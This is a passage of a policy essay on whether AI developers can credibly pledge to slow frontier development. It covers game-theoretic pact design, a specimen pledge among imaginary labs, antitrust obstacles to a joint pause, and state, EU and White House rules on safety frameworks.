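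In the lower part of that range, the most successful developers committed, stayed safe with partners that had also committed, raced against those that refused, and punished cheats. Refusing to commit brought no advantage, because the other developer then raced too. This strategy worked well when punishment slowed the cheat by 1 unit of speed and the punisher by only 0.3. When it slowed both by 1 unit, some developers that committed and then cheated survived. Punishment by an institution gave similar results.

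Han and colleagues also tried punishing all unsafe development, whether or not the developer had promised safety. This discouraged risk-taking at low levels of danger, where risk-taking was beneficial in the model. But a disaster in the model hurts only the developer that took the risk, so this part of the result does not apply well to dangers that the public would share. The model also assumes that developers notice cheating promptly and can slow the cheater down. In their earlier work with more than two developers, the range in which safety wins unaided shrank and eventually disappeared as more developers joined the race.

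The model supports a pledge that binds a company only while its partners are bound, provided that others can punish cheating at little loss to themselves. Deposits could make that possible if each signer gave money to an independent trustee before the restraint began and a signer that cheated lost its deposit. If Alder, the imaginary developer, could gain $3 billion by cheating and had a 60% chance of being caught, its deposit would have to be at least $5 billion. At a 20% chance, it would have to be at least $15 billion. A forfeited deposit should go to a public cause and not to the other signers, who would otherwise profit from accusing Alder.

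A penalty also gives evaluators more time. In the repeated game with *d* at 0.8, a fine of 10 points on discovery would extend the limit from just under five months to about seven.

### When the restraint ends

A pact with a known final day can fail well before then. On the last day, nobody can punish cheating by ending the pact, so every signer has a reason to cheat. If they all expect this, they have no reason to hold back the day before either, and the same logic applies back to the first day. Real companies may not reason that far ahead, but they would probably spend the final weeks preparing to race as soon as the pact ended.

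The signers could instead pause until their safeguards met an agreed standard, but they would want to leave the pledge if that looked likely to take years. Anthropic gave up its own promise to pause partly for this reason.

The pact would probably work best with short terms, which the evaluator would renew until the safeguards were good enough. Nobody would know in advance which term would be the last. Signers should also be free to leave after giving notice, and the evaluator should stay until the notice runs out. Companies that can leave openly have less reason to cheat, and the notice gives their rivals time to respond.

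### Labs outside the pact

Even a pact that every signer keeps may not last long if other developers continue. Suppose the signers are six months ahead of the best outsider. If the signers stop and the outsider continues at its old speed, it will catch up in six months. If the signers work at half speed, catching up will take the outsider a year.

The simplest protection is an escape clause that frees all the signers from the pledge when an outsider gets too close to catching up. But then one reckless company can end everyone else's restraint. The clause could instead let the signers go only as fast as they need to stay, say, three months ahead. If they started with a six-month lead, they could stop completely for three months and then move at the outsider's pace, which would still be slower than racing each other.

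Chinese labs are the hardest outsiders to deal with, because American law and investors have little power over them. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while maintaining export controls on chips. He welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also supports three bills on chip controls and thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

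Export controls can let American labs wait longer without losing their lead, but they also give Chinese labs less reason to join a pact. A Chinese developer that joined would be agreeing to stay in second place while the US government kept the best chips from it. The obvious thing to offer in return would be more chips, which Amodei wants to withhold.

Musk's proposal for shared testing included "three or four of the leading Chinese companies", but Rubio-Licht thinks their cooperation may be hard to get. Checking a limit on training would be even harder, because each country would have to open its most valuable companies to evaluators the other trusted. A narrower agreement, for example to test whether models can help with biological weapons, might be a more realistic start, because both sides would give up little and neither would gain much by cheating.

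### A specimen pledge

If competition law allowed it, Alder and two imaginary rivals, Birch and Cedar, might sign something like this:

1. This pledge takes effect when Alder, Birch and Cedar have all signed it and each has deposited $5 billion with an independent trustee.
2. The restraint begins when our shared evaluator reports that any signer's model has passed the agreed tests of research ability.
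3. From then on, no signer will train a model with more computing power than the largest run any of us has completed, or use a model finished after that date in its own AI research.
4. The evaluator will have employee-like access to all three companies and will publish a monthly finding on whether each has complied. No signer may edit or delay the finding. Expelling the evaluator is a breach.
5. A signer accused of any other breach has 14 days to reply. If a second evaluator confirms the breach within another 30 days, the signer loses its deposit and the others are free to resume.
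6. The restraint lasts 90 days, and the evaluator will renew it until every signer's safeguards meet the agreed standard. A signer may leave on 60 days' notice. If an outsider comes within three months of our best model, we may move at its pace.

Suppose Alder cheats by renting chips abroad through a subsidiary and starting a forbidden run, which it expects to be worth $500 million a month. The run doesn't appear in the logs that the evaluator sees, but it might show up in the invoices, and the engineers working on it would know they were breaking a published rule. If the evaluator has a 20% chance of discovering the run each month, it has a 74% chance of discovering it within six months. Alder would gain at most $3 billion in that time and lose an average of $3.7 billion from its deposit, so cheating would not pay. But if Alder thought the secret model would give it an unbeatable lead worth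 $100 billion, the deposit would not deter it.

False alarms are a more everyday problem. Birch might double its use of chips because a new product is popular, and the evaluator might mistake this for a training run. If the evaluator makes this mistake in 2% of its monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm among the three companies in a year is 52%. A pact that ended at the first suspicion would probably not last. If the second evaluator makes mistakes just as often but independently, the chance of a confirmed false alarm falls to about 1.4%. In practice it would be higher, because both evaluators might misread the same records.

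The second check also gives a real cheat up to 44 more days. The first evaluator still has about three and a half months to become suspicious if *d* is 0.8, but only a few days if *d* is 0.5. Near the end of a race, the signers would have to shorten the second check and accept more false alarms.

The new entrant, Elm, was founded by former Cedar researchers. It is six months behind and has not signed. Three months after the restraint begins, Elm is only three months behind, and the other companies may start moving at its pace. They can invite Elm to join, and the third clause gives it some reason to accept, because Elm could train up to the size of their largest run while they waited. If Elm thinks it can win outright, it will refuse, and the others cannot penalise it under the pledge because it never paid a deposit.

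## Whether competition law lets rivals agree to slow down

Alder, Birch and Cedar could sign their pledge only if competition law allowed it, and American law may well forbid it.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company that decides on its own to delay a model does not break it, even if its rivals later do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint alleging similar behaviour by competitors must also include facts that suggest they agreed on it.

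Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds without considering the companies' reasons, because these agreements almost always hurt customers. The standard examples are fixing prices, dividing up a market and limiting output.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause can look like a limit on output, because competitors are agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. If Alder, Birch and Cedar all hold back their next models, subscribers go on paying for the old ones, and none of the three has to cut its price or spend more on research to keep its subscribers.

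A court might still weigh an agreement's effects before deciding whether it is illegal. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that limits on output were ordinarily illegal outright. Yet it applied the rule of reason to a college sports association's limits on televised football, because teams cannot play each other without agreeing on some rules. The association lost even under that test. AI developers would find it harder to argue that they need to cooperate, since each can build and sell models without the others. Their better hope may be that judges hesitate to condemn outright a kind of agreement they have never seen.

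### Three ways to pause

Suppose Alder's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, the newspapers report it, and Birch and Cedar each decide to pause because the public is alarmed. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees little legal risk in this because the companies have not agreed to anything. The risk rises if Birch's chief executive first phones Cedar's to ask what Cedar plans to do.

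OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it shows how easily a company can go from acting alone to making an agreement. OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent, but Felstead points out that the rival would presumably have to accept the help. Once the two companies had worked out the terms, they would have an agreement.

A formal pact is much riskier. The features that make a pause hold, such as firm commitments, notice to rivals, checks and penalties for cheating, also prove that an agreement exists and show its terms. The specimen pledge would give a plaintiff most of that proof. A court that found the pledge illegal might also refuse to make Alder forfeit its deposit for breaking it.

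Alternatively, the three companies could each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, promising to pause if any company's model failed the auditor's tests. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave it no discretion. But a failure at Alder would still keep Birch's product off the market. Courts can also infer a single agreement from separate contracts if each company signed because it expected the others to. A clause saying that no contract takes effect until all three companies have signed would be strong evidence of that.

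Under any of these arrangements, a pause is probably easier to defend if it covers one dangerous ability, begins and ends with published test results, and expires unless the auditor renews it. It is harder to defend if the companies discuss prices, customers or launch dates.

Some terms that make a pact more stable would be especially hard to defend in court. In the unequal game, the leader could pay the follower to join a halt, but that would mean sharing revenue with a competitor in return for less competition. The specimen pledge lets its signers speed up when Elm comes within three months of them, which a judge could read as a plan to keep a new entrant behind.

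### Whether safety is a defence

The companies would argue that they paused to prevent a catastrophe. A court that condemned the pact outright would not consider this argument, and the argument might not help much under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". One of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the decision arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

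This is awkward for AI developers, because the usual argument for a joint slowdown is that competition makes each of them careless. They would do better to argue that their agreement improves competition, for example by giving customers a reliable safety test for comparing models. But that argument supports shared testing more than a halt.

Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. That may be right, but a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so AI differs mainly in the scale of the harm.

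Even a good defence may not reassure a company's lawyers. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of the pact. Suppose Alder has 20 million subscribers, and a jury decides that a three-month pause cost each of them $5 a month. Their losses would total $300 million, so Alder would owe $900 million, on top of the sales it lost by waiting. Competition law would then make a pledge more expensive to keep, whereas most of the other forces that could hold a company to its word penalise breaking it.

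### When a public pledge becomes evidence

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The subscribers claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

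The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses, and treats Amodei's essay as an offer that his rivals accepted (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that these statements show the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

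The evidence of an agreement on pace looks weak, because none of the executives said how much to slow down or when. The labs' releases that autumn will also make it hard to show that subscribers lost much. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it suggests private talks, but companies can discuss safety tests without agreeing to slow down. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

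An announcement can lead to legal action even if no rival goes along with it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, can also act against "unfair methods of competition", and has used this power against companies that invited rivals to collude. In 2006 it brought and settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Valassis's chief executive had told analysts that the company would raise its prices and stop fighting for market share, but would return to the price war if its main rival kept going after its customers.

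"We will wait if you wait" has much the same form. The Anthropic Institute's statement that it expected to slow down if other leading developers did is probably much safer, because it was vague and was part of a public policy debate. A pledge that named Birch and Cedar, specified six months and included instructions for accepting would be closer to the coupon case. Legal caution may be one reason no lab has promised a definite slowdown, but a lab that did not want to slow down would be just as vague.

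### What the government could change

The main proposals differ in how much protection they would give a joint pause.

| Proposal | What it would do | Protection for a joint pause |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Explain how the Justice Department and FTC would judge safety cooperation | Partial, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue |
| Business review letter | State the Justice Department's view of one specific plan | Partial, for the same reason |
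| Wider cooperative research statute | Guarantee the rule of reason and limit damages | Good, if Congress removed the ban on output limits |
| New exemption | Make certain safety cooperation lawful | Depends on whether the text covers pauses |

New guidance would be the quickest option. The Justice Department and FTC published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal. By late June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and several submissions asked them to protect safety cooperation among AI labs. A later administration could also withdraw any new guidelines.

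The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of their research can limit their liability to actual damages rather than triple damages. The Act would probably cover joint work on safety tests. But it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product, so it probably would not cover a pause. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

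Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute drafted a bill in 2025 that would give the same protection to information and assistance relating to the risks of frontier models. Felstead considers the idea promising, but a commitment to stop training is not clearly "information" or "assistance". A company could use such a law to warn its rivals about a dangerous ability and still be unsure whether it could legally agree with them to stop training.

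None of the proposals for Congress had much political support in autumn 2026. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulation and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' requests as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The White House accord does not solve the problem, because a voluntary accord cannot suspend a statute.

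Most of the experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed a formal exemption, but many thought guidance or review letters would be useful. One feared that new technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete.

American approval would not protect the companies in Europe. EU law prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", though it allows some that promote progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit.

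### Excuse, deterrent or cover for a cartel

Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Some evidence supports them. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025, and several leading developers share safety information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Altman's willingness to begin without an exemption also supports Hanley and Rao's view.

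Felstead replies that uncertainty can deter companies even from cooperation that a court would eventually allow. He suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may have tested only public models because they feared regulators. But they also had trade secrets to protect, so the example is weak evidence that legal uncertainty deterred them.

The fear of breaking competition law seems exaggerated for shared testing but reasonable for a binding limit on progress. Amodei made a similar distinction in September, when he described only "some forms of coordination" as legally challenging. Competition law never stopped companies from keeping promises to pause on their own, so it does not explain why they have weakened those promises.

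The worry about cartels is also reasonable. If Alder, Birch and Cedar could lawfully stop together, they could save hundreds of millions of dollars a month on training while their customers had no better alternative. They might believe they were protecting the public and still stop for longer than safety required. Companies can also use safety standards to hide an agreement to do less for the public. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum.

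A narrow exemption could reduce this danger. It could cover only pauses that an outside evaluator triggers and ends, prohibit any discussion of prices or customers, and let the Justice Department or FTC sue to stop abuse, as the Law Reform Institute's bill would. Those limits would make the exemption much less attractive to a cartel, which would want to choose for itself when to stop and resume. Some risk would remain because the companies might influence an evaluator that depends on them for access.

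A developer that wants to cooperate could, without waiting for Congress, draft a specific pact with its rivals' lawyers and ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before anyone signed. If the reply was unfavourable, the developer would at least learn which terms the government objected to. A favourable reply would make it harder for the developer to blame competition law for not slowing down.

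## What law adds to a company's own pledge

Competition law may stop Alder, Birch and Cedar from agreeing to wait, but a legislature could order all three to wait. Such an order would penalize Alder for releasing the third model early. Alder would also lose less business by waiting, because Birch would have to pass the same test and Alder's customers would have fewer alternatives in the meantime.

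The laws passed by December 2026 are more modest. They mostly require each developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework.

### How a pledge becomes a duty

California's SB 53 applies in full to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks.

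California's SB 53 requires a company to comply with the safety framework it publishes, which turns a promise into a legal duty. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9% (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project). xAI said the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding. At the time, it risked only criticism. If a company did the same now with a framework published under SB 53, California's attorney general, who enforces the act (Morrison Foerster, 2025), could sue, and a judge would decide whether to accept the company's excuse.

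New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires the same kind of framework as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The state's financial regulator will have "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) puts it, so it may be able to tighten some details without new legislation. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that the state's attorney general can also enforce parts of the act.

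Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Unlike the other two states' laws, it requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act applies to the makers of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market, whatever their revenue. Companies may sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories commit to a framework like the American ones, and they also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. That promise is the closest any of these rules comes to a duty to pause, although the company makes the first judgment. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only its safety chapter, but both still have to obey the act.

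| Law | May a company rewrite its framework? | Who enforces the law | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, on much the same terms | Financial regulator and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, but a signatory must send the new version to the EU's AI Office | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more |

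A large gap in the American laws is that they let developers rewrite their own commitments. If Alder's board weakens the wording on Tuesday and the model goes on sale on Thursday, Alder has probably not violated SB 53, which gives it 30 days to publish the change and its reasons. The statute is looser than Anthropic's voluntary policy, which requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. The European rules are tighter because the AI Office sees the new text and can object that it no longer meets the act. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes a similar contrast in reporting on models, where California requires disclosure to the public and the EU to regulators.

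A duty to follow its own framework can also discourage a company from promising much in it. Gallagher calls the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to satisfy SB 53, "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy, and says it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She works for a watchdog that campaigns on this issue, but the incentive she describes is real. If Birch's framework promises little, Alder takes on legal risk by promising more. If Alder writes a weak framework instead, an auditor who checks Alder against it will find that it complied.

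### What a violation would cost

Suppose Alder forgets to change its framework and releases the third model with its faulty filters, saving $2 billion. In California it risks a fine of $1 million, which is 0.05% of what it saved and roughly what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. If a court counted each day of the four months as a separate violation, the total would be about $120 million, or 6% of the savings.

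The European maximum is much larger. If Alder's annual revenue is $60 billion, 3% of that is $1.8 billion, nearly all of what it saved. The Commission can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. If Alder thinks it has a 25% chance of paying the full amount, the expected fine is $450 million.

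The state laws may do more by making a company's reputation easier to damage than by imposing fines. Without a law, Alder had a 24% chance of losing $2.5 billion over a broken promise, because the loss required four steps that each had a 70% chance. SB 53 should make two of those steps more likely. Alder must publish a promise, and outsiders are more likely to find out if Alder breaks it, since the company has to report serious incidents and cannot lie about its compliance. If those two steps each have a 90% chance, the overall chance rises to 40% and the expected loss rises from $600 million to about $1 billion. That increase is about 400 times the fine, but Alder is still better off breaking its promise.

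These sums leave out some reasons companies obey laws with small fines. Their own lawyers object to breaking the law, and large customers may refuse to deal with a supplier that does. More general laws can also apply to a broken promise, through consumer and securities suits over misleading statements or cases like the one California brought against OpenAI in November.

### What "morally binding" amounts to

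Governments also obtained several pledges from AI companies in autumn 2026 without passing a law. Under the White House accord of 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to four layers of control. Mascellino lists them:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
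3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Some were already doing part of this or had promised to, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord doesn't specify how good the controls must be or when a company should stop.

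President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers.

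A company that broke the accord would therefore lose some public trust, as it would for breaking an ordinary pledge, and might anger the president. His anger can be expensive, as it was for Anthropic in February. But Anthropic had angered him by keeping limits on the use of its models, so a company can't assume that he would punish only broken safety promises.

The Paris Call of 9 November has a wider range of signatories and even looser terms. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies. It added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitted Japan's Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI were on neither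 list.

Developers that signed the Paris Call agreed to disclose the known risks of their models and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to have mechanisms for shutting a model down, even during training, but did not promise to use them under any particular condition. The declaration sets no deadline and no penalty. Its strongest clause commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so that clause's force depends on what those authorities require.

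On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others had agreed to ten principles for "human-centred" AI after a meeting with King Charles. This was the third such pledge Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in less than ten weeks, and none of the three obliges them to delay a model if a rival does.

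### Amodei's plan and a regulator for the industry

Dario Amodei wants a law that goes much further. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed in June that powerful models be tested as aeroplanes are. A qualified outsider would assess each model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

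His November essay added restrictions that would apply before a release. The government could block risky training, evaluators would work inside the labs, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Rules that apply only at release would not cover a dangerous model that a company kept for its own research. Anthropic voluntarily agreed to try a 14-day wait, but its chief executive would accept one at least four times as long if the law made his rivals wait too.

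Other developers have backed parts of this approach. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require evaluators inside the labs. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a standards body like the one Demis Hassabis proposed in July.

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) explains how an AI version could work. Every brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade. Members fund it, and the government's markets regulator, the SEC, approves its rules. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or ban it permanently, and the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Small rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days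 to reverse them.

Thomas proposes that Congress create a similar agency for AI and require every large developer to join a body supervised by that agency. The Frontier Model Forum could become that body. Each company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. If Alder released its third model before passing the required tests, the body could suspend it. At $500 million a month, a six-month suspension would cost Alder $3 billion, more than it gained by releasing early. Membership would also solve much of the antitrust problem, because Congress would have authorised the companies to set common rules.

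### Capture, China and the White House

Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The fear is that the leading companies will write rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so compliance costs would keep few rivals out. That seems right for companies trying to match Anthropic or OpenAI, as long as the rules apply only to the largest models. A rule that also covered cheaper open-weight models could seriously damage competition.

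A standards body could also become too friendly to its members. FINRA's predecessor failed to stop Nasdaq dealers from avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high at customers' expense. The scandal broke in 1994, and the SEC later required seats for the public on the boards of such bodies. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, each with far more political influence than a typical broker. Thomas thinks so few companies would be easier to watch. But they would also find it easier to agree on a weak rule, so the supervising agency would have to be willing to overrule them.

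A government that can block models could also use that power to punish a company for other reasons. Amodei's June proposal would limit the power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. Those protections look essential after the Pentagon's treatment of his own company.

Trump's main objection is China. He told reporters that the race would have no "second place", and said of cooperation with Beijing, "Why would I want to do anything?" The objection has some force against a long halt. Two 90-day waits could use up most of the six-to-seven-month American lead in hacking if each delayed progress by its full length. The objection has much less force against testing, which takes weeks, or against inspections that take place while a company keeps working.

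*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president made clear on the day of the accord that the White House also prefers cooperation with the companies to regulation. Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Amodei's plan therefore had little chance of becoming federal law in 2026.

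### How laws come undone

Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, told NPR that legal liability, regulation and a change in the race are "the only way" to reduce the risks of AI. People who hold this view often compare a pledge that a company can drop with a law that a government enforces, but governments also compete, for investment and military power, and can drop a rule for the same reasons as a company. A law is binding only if the state enforces it even when it would gain by not doing so.

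Both California and New York weakened their laws before they took effect. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later (Goodwin, 2025). New York's legislature passed a similar ban on risky releases in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and had it changed to resemble California's law. The revised version dropped the ban. It also omitted mandatory outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The maximum fines fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

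So both states gave up the rule that came closest to a promise to pause, just as four leading companies weakened theirs. In each case, the requirement to publish survived. The New York legislature wrote in the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that its intent was "to create more transparency". But states can also go further than each other, as Illinois did when it passed the audit requirement that New York had dropped.

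The federal government may override all three. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later anyway, as Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes. An executive order can't cancel state laws by itself, but Congress can, and in March 2026 the White House asked it to do so without proposing a federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them. Europe has also come under pressure, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses by more than a year, although those are separate from its rules on frontier models.

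A law takes longer to loosen than a company's pledge. Anthropic's board could approve five versions of its policy in 2026, while a state that wants to loosen a statute needs a public vote and a governor's signature. The delay is valuable when the temptation to break a rule lasts only a few months. But the American statutes protect only the duty to have a framework and follow it, and the company's board still decides what the framework says.

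A developer's own pledge can therefore sometimes bind it without a law. OpenAI held back Astra partly because of its own framework, and Anthropic accepted a heavy penalty from the Pentagon to keep two limits that no statute required. No American law yet requires a frontier developer to pause, so current law adds very little to a pledge to pause. A law like the one Amodei proposed would add a great deal, mainly because it would apply to everyone.

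### Whether pledges help or delay regulation

Amodei argues that voluntary practice and transparency laws came first by design, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have missed them. In his view, disclosure would produce the evidence for better rules later. SB 53, which made an existing voluntary practice compulsory, partly supports him. According to its findings, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an "industry best practice", but not all of them were reporting enough.

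Voluntary practice can also create support for a law within the industry. Once Alder is paying for good filters, it would like Birch to pay for them too. Anthropic supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois after publishing its own framework for years. But a company gains much less from a law that would make it stop than from one that requires what it already does. The laws that passed are close to what the leading companies were already doing.

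The argument that pledges delay law is easiest to make about Washington. Seven companies gave their first commitments to the White House in July 2023, and more than three years later Congress had passed no law on frontier safety. The 2026 accord states that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps". Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called the accord "a start", but Sacks celebrated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, as Basu reported. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation.

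The accord probably did little by itself to delay new rules, because Trump opposed them before anyone signed it. It may do more harm in Congress, where a member who doesn't want to vote on a bill can now cite the accord as a reason not to. Pledges seem to affect what a law contains more than whether it passes. California's legislators wanted to act and used the companies' frameworks as a template. The accord gave the White House a substitute for rules it didn't want.

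A company's position on actual bills is more informative than its signature on another declaration. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's promise of "substantial financial backing" for its own proposal are more informative than the Paris Call because both could lead to rules that the companies can't rewrite. Continued support for a bill that would delay their next model would be more informative still.
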